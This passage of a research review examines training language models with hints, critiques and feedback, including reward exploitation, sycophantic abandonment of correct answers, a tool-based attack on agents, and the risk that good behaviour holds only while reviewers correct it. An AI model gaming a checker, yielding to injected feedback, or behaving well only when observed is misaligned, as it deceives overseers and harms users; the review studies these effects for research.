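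| Finetuning on answers that open with questions about the setup | 99.5% of answers opened with questions | No improvement over the untrained model |
| Reward for using the setup in the answer | The model exploited the scoring | No valid measurement |

The hint appeared in every prompt at the first update, and the probability of including it then fell steadily to zero at the sixtieth. The model did not retain most of what the hint had supplied. On 59 problems that had become solvable with the hint, the model's correct answers with the hint established 62 of 68 disputed points about the setup. Late in training, its answers without the hint established 12 of 57. Generic advice of the same length led to about the same score on new problems as the hint.

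Yang replaced failed answers with hinted ones and, as in HINT, removed the hint from the update, but did not use any weighting. The model learned the problems it had seen solved, but its score on 371 other training problems fell by 5.1 points. When Yang instead rewarded the model for writing out a setup, the setups improved but the final answers did not. More complete setups were not clearly more likely to lead to correct answers, and 80% of the wrong answers had used every point in the reference setup, so the setup was not the only obstacle for many problems.

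When a stronger model asked questions about the setup, without giving answers, the share of the 160 hard problems that the model solved at least partly in eight attempts rose from 6.2% to 17.5%. Yang therefore took 210 of the model's own correct answers, added questions written by Claude Sonnet 5 to the start of each, and finetuned the model on them. The finetuned model asked questions in 99.5% of its answers. Those answers were right 2.0% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the few without questions, and the model's own questions helped it no more than a generic checklist did. Yang did not go on to reinforcement learning because the finetuned model missed the scores set as a condition for continuing, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewards could have made the questions more useful.

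In the last experiment, the model learned to add units to its answers because the checker required them. This nearly doubled its apparent score without improving its physics.

### How far the negative result conflicts with the others

Yang did not show carry-over beyond plain reinforcement learning in any of the four experiments with a valid measurement. But the tests could not reliably detect differences of less than about three points, so Yang could easily have missed a gain as large as self-hinting's over plain GRPO, which was 1.2 to 2.0 points. The interval for the withdrawn hint includes gains of that size, and training with the hint scored 1.9 points higher than a second run of plain reinforcement learning (−0.1 to +3.9). The other two measurements from reinforcement learning are harder to reconcile with a benefit, since both scores were clearly lower than plain reinforcement learning's.

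Yang's runs were also short. With 96 problems in each of 60 updates, they made 5,760 visits to problems, or about two per problem. Liao and colleagues' runs made 64,000 visits, about four per question. A model that rarely succeeds may need several visits before a reward has much effect. When Yang trained repeatedly on 60 hard problems, success on them rose from 10% to 28%, but success on other hard problems did not improve.

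The subject may also matter. Competition mathematics reuses a stock of techniques, so a model can learn something from a hint for one problem that helps with the next, whereas a physical setup may be more specific to its problem. Yang raises this possibility but did not test it. The hard training problems and the test problems also came largely from different collections, which makes it harder for learning to carry over. To check this, Yang wrote an easier variant of each of the 160 training problems, using the same physics and method. None of the ways of supplying the setup beat plain reinforcement learning on these variants either, so the change of collection does not fully explain the result.

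Yang's test was stricter in two ways. Yang fixed the test problems before training, while Liao and colleagues reported whichever checkpoint scored best on their tests. Yang also separated correct reasoning from finishing within the limit of about 12,000 tokens. Under plain reinforcement learning, the share of answers that finished rose from 39% to 69%, while the accuracy of finished answers stayed at 38%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from finishing more answers. Yang points out that the studies of hints do not control for this, so some of their gains may have the same source.

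The studies agree more about problems that the model practised with help. Guided copies in POPE and hinted answers in Yang's experiment both made the model much better at solving those same problems without help. The evidence for new problems is weaker, even from larger training runs. Yang examined two publicly released models, QuestA, trained with a partial solution in every prompt, and KnowRL, trained with hints in about four prompts out of five. On a set of 671 harder physics problems, QuestA reliably solved ten that their starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts, and KnowRL reliably solved nine. Yang had a language model check these 19 successes closely, and it confirmed 13. Both models newly solved more problems than any of the other eighteen models Yang tested, but the two had trained on the same problems, which may explain their lead better than the hints do.

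## When feedback is also available in use

Withdrawing feedback during training makes sense if the model will later have to work without it. A coding agent seldom has to, because it can run its program, read the error message and try again. Song and colleagues note that models in use can often get execution feedback through their tools, but that most other feedback, such as a person's comments, will be missing.

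How much dependence on feedback lowers a model's performance in use therefore depends partly on how often feedback arrives. Suppose one model solves 31% of tasks at the first attempt and 75% after feedback, while another, trained without feedback, solves 44% and 56%. If a share u of the tasks comes with feedback, the first model solves 31 + 44u percent and the second 44 + 12u percent. The two are equal when u is 13/32, or about 41%, and above that the first model solves more. The share is close to 100% when feedback comes from a compiler and close to zero when it comes from users who rarely write back.

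### How much feedback adds at test time

Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, gave eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, up to twenty rounds at each task, with all earlier attempts in the prompt. On two sets of programming tasks, feedback from public tests raised average accuracy from 66.4% to 75.0%. The models' own critiques raised it to 73.4%, so most of the gain did not require running the code.

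Extra rounds use many tokens. On AIME 2025, retrying with verdicts of right or wrong brought accuracy to 84.6%, using about 108,000 tokens. Retrying without feedback used almost as many tokens but reached 74.1%, so the verdicts made the retries more productive. A method that reuses notes from earlier problems reached 74.7% with 11,000 tokens, which is about ten points lower than retrying with verdicts but uses about a tenth of the tokens.

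People's comments help more when they are specific. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash successfully handled errors planted in text 81.7% of the time without feedback. A blunt "that's incorrect" raised this to 84.9%, and a comment on what was wrong raised it to 90.9%.

Even accurate execution feedback can fail to help. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models as agents and found that all six became more likely to repeat a failed tool call after it appeared in the transcript with its error message. When the models always chose the most probable next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call in the prompt to copy, and the error message made little difference. Such models lack the skill of using feedback, which is a good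 reason to train it.

### Training models to use a teacher's comments

In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) make this skill the goal of training. A student model attempts a problem. If the answer is wrong, a teacher comments on it and the student tries again. The teacher can be the same model as the student because it also sees the reference solution or the results of hidden tests. It is told not to reveal the answer, and the researchers' checks found that it revealed the answer in about 0.3% of cases. The student earns one point if it gets the answer right, which ends the episode, and nothing if it runs out of turns.

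The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on competition mathematics, giving the same reward for a correct answer on any turn. Its first attempts still improved about as much as they did with single-turn reinforcement learning or finetuning on solutions. On later turns, the model trained with a teacher increasingly outperformed the others. This agrees with most of Song and colleagues' results for multi-turn GRPO.

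The skill also carried over to other subjects. The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics alone and then tested it with a teacher on visual puzzles, programming and linguistics:

| Score with a teacher (%) | Before training | Single-turn training | Training with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

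Two thirds of the total gain came from the linguistics problems. The average score rose by nearly five points on ten other multi-turn tasks without a teacher, such as Wordle and solving a maze. Most of that increase came from three of the ten, and the score on code editing fell from 21.3% to 18.7%.

Transcripts suggest that the trained model makes better use of corrections. On one differential equation, the original Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong formula three times despite precise corrections, the last time without any reasoning. The trained model changed its approach after each comment and reached the answer on its third attempt. A version that also learned to predict the teacher's comments could improve further by criticizing its own answers.

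Trainers can use both revisions and first attempts. Li and colleagues reserve a marked slot for feedback in the model's reasoning and leave it empty on first attempts, so the model is trained both with and without help. Their method improved unaided answers. It also beat the competing methods at each turn when GPT-4o supplied feedback on TheoremQA, a set of questions that require applying theorems.

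Training an agent only to repair mistakes is riskier. Zeng and colleagues normally mix some of an agent's correct steps into its training on critiques, at a tenth of the weight. When they removed the correct steps, one agent's success rate on customer service tasks fell from 60.3% to 53.2%. They think this happened because the agent had seen only situations that followed a mistake, while most steps in a real task are ordinary.

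### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

Another group of methods keeps feedback in the prompt, but the feedback describes the answer the model is about to write rather than the previous answer, as a critique does in a revision. The feedback can therefore serve as a request.

An early example is ALT, short for alignment with textual feedback, which Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) present in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*. A model writes several continuations of a text, and a scoring program labels each one on a scale from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". The researchers finetune the model to produce each continuation when its label comes before the prompt. They then ask the model for "nontoxic" text, label the results and repeat. ALT teaches the model which kinds of text go with which labels. Tayal and colleagues describe it loosely as learning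 to map critiques to corrections, although the method doesn't correct any text.

On prompts chosen to elicit toxic text, the average toxicity of the worst of 25 continuations fell to 0.082 with ALT, compared with 0.148 for the same method using number-like codes instead of words. The paper also reports a 62% reduction compared with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but this overstates the advantage. The PPO score came from an older version of the toxicity scorer, and the newer version gave one competing method a score a quarter lower even though the method hadn't changed.

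For summaries, the labels ran from "Horrible" to "Excellent". GPT-4 rated ALT's summaries on par with PPO's, though ALT used about a sixth as many training prompts. But when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote free-form comments in place of the fixed labels, the summaries were no better than before training. The researchers suspect the problem was GPT-3.5 Turbo's feedback, which sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary.

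Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, made free-form comments work. Their model, which they call a feedback-conditional policy, rests on Bayes' rule. Write π₀ for the starting model and h(c | x, y) for the probability that a critic responds to answer y with feedback c. The target is:

- π(y | x, c) ∝ π₀(y | x) · h(c | x, y)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the starting model is right 20% of the time, and the critic praises 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, of the praised answers are right. A model that has learned this relationship should therefore be right 69% of the time when prompted for an answer that would earn praise, and about 3% of the time when prompted for one that would earn criticism.

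Training has an offline stage, which uses answers from the starting model, and an online stage, which uses new ones:

1. The starting model answers each question eight times. The researchers keep questions with both right and wrong answers and choose one of each.
2. GPT-5 nano writes feedback on the chosen answers.
3. Finetuning makes each answer more probable when its own feedback comes before the question.
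4. In the online stage, the researchers put praise from the collected feedback before a question, and the model answers.
5. GPT-5 nano reviews the new answer, and the model trains on it with the actual review in place of the praise.

The last step corrects the model's predictions of which answers earn praise. If it writes a wrong answer when asked for a praiseworthy one, it learns to associate that answer with the criticism it received. The model needs no critic at test time, because the prompt contains a randomly chosen line of praise, such as one calling the answer accurate, clear and concise, followed by the question.

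| Average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Five mathematics tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Finetuned on correct answers | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline stage | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Finetuned on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

With both stages, the method matches the best alternative on each set of tests. GRPO used scores from the same critic, so both methods had the same source of supervision. However, the paper's claim that the method needs no verifier or data filtering is too strong, because the researchers chose answers for the offline stage by correctness and used the critic's numerical scores to pick out the praise.

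They also found that praise for brevity made training unstable. The model's answers grew shorter, received more praise for being short, and became shorter still. Removing comments about length solved the problem.

On MATH500, the model scored 68.5% when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism, compared with 63.8% for the untrained model. In a sense the model depends strongly on feedback, but this causes almost no difficulty in use, because the praise contains no information about the question and a developer can add the same sentence to every prompt. The scores in the table therefore amount to single-turn performance.

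Luo and colleagues suggest an empty feedback field as a neutral condition for future work, but they do not report how well the model does when given only the question. Gao and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for concern, since models that had always seen website addresses during pretraining did worse when the addresses were missing.

### When the feedback is wrong

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, a study from October 2026, measured the effect of mistaken criticism by telling a chemistry model that its answer was wrong whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and repaired only about 6% of its wrong ones. Compared with a neutral request to review the answer, the false criticism lowered accuracy by 3 to 9 points. The damage was worst after preference optimization, which trains a model on judgements about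 which of two answers is better.

Whether indiscriminate criticism helps on balance depends on three numbers. If a is the accuracy of first attempts, r the share of wrong answers that the model repairs and k the share of correct answers it abandons, the change in accuracy is:

- (1 − a) r − a k

This is positive only when a is below r / (r + k). The chemistry model's threshold is between 16% and 21%, and its accuracy was well above that. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two models, which gave up 42% and 43% of their correct answers under pushback and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. Their thresholds are about 23% and 25%.

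These rates also depend on how much space the model has to reason in its reply. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged Qwen3-4B's answers to multiple-choice questions without giving a reason. When replies were limited to 96 tokens, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model corrected 43% of its wrong answers and accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

Even a critic that objects mainly to wrong answers can start to lower accuracy as the model improves. Suppose a critic objects to 90% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, and the model repairs half of the criticized wrong answers and abandons 30% of the criticized correct ones. If 80% of the model's first attempts are correct, the critic raises accuracy by 6.6 points. At 95%, it lowers accuracy by 0.6 points, because few wrong answers are left to repair.

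Stronger models seem to resist false feedback better. When Tu and colleagues told models in every round that they were wrong, o4-mini scored 72.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 78.8% when it used its own critiques. GPT-5 mini scored 79.3% and 79.9%, respectively. But each figure comes from the best of twenty rounds, which can hide correct answers that the model gave up in other rounds.

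*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model not to yield to pushback that offers no new information can also make it worse at correcting an error when the user supplies evidence. Counting changed answers doesn't distinguish these two behaviors. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed about 760,000 challenges to eleven frontier models and found that one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work. *ReCrit* (2026) builds the distinction into training by treating a change from right to wrong after criticism as a separate target for reinforcement learning.

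Wrong feedback can also be deliberate. Tayal and colleagues cite a 2025 attack through an agent's tools that succeeded against GPT-4o 96.7% of the time. If a model trusts any text that appears where it expects feedback, an attacker can use that text to control it.

### Consequences for oversight

People who supervise a model by correcting it may see better behaviour than its users do. Suppose 70% of the model's first attempts are acceptable, and reviewers check 5% of answers, of which 95% are acceptable after the reviewers' comments. Users, who mostly receive first attempts, get acceptable answers only about 71% of the time. Training that improves only the revisions would improve the reviewers' results but leave the answers that nearly all users receive unchanged.

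Klissarov and colleagues did not test whether good behaviour might last only while someone corrects it. That possibility is an inference from experiments on mathematics, programs and puzzles. They ask whether their training could encourage sycophancy and leave the question open. They also say that their method does not turn what a model learns in a conversation into a permanent ability, so the same correction may be necessary again in a later conversation. There is better evidence that good behaviour lasts without correction when training leaves out the critique, since the model in *Constitutional AI* remained less harmful when nobody was criticizing it.

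Models trained to treat feedback as a request may also produce bad answers on request, because they learn from bad examples. ALT trains on labelled toxic and harmless continuations, and the feedback-conditional policy learns from bad answers in the same way. The policy's low score under harsh criticism shows that anyone who can write that part of the prompt can still elicit poor behaviour. Abadal Lloret and colleagues measured ALT's toxicity with "nontoxic" in the prompt, so their result does not show how the model behaves without that word.

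A direct test would be to train a model with reviewers on a safety-related behaviour, such as reporting its own mistakes, and then remove the reviewers from a random share of new tasks without indicating this in the prompt. Comparing the model's first attempts with and without reviewers, and comparing both with its attempts before training, would show how much of the improvement depends on a reviewer being present.

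### What to measure

The main score should measure performance under the conditions in which people will use the model. A second score should check for the failure that those conditions make most likely.

| Available in use | Main score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task | First attempts | First attempts of a model trained without feedback |
| A fixed request, such as a line of praise | First attempts with the request | First attempts without it |
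| A compiler or tests | Success within the permitted turns and cost | Plain retries at the same cost |
| A person who sometimes replies | First attempts and revisions, weighted by how often the person replies | Correct answers abandoned after mistaken criticism |

When the model writes programs, the tests that decide the final score should differ from those whose results it sees, or it may learn to pass only the tests it sees. When a person sometimes replies, the weighting should use a realistic estimate of how often that happens. If that estimate is uncertain, the break-even share is more useful than a single average. In the example where the break-even share is 41%, a developer who expects comments on 10% to 20% of answers can choose the model with better first attempts without knowing the exact figure.
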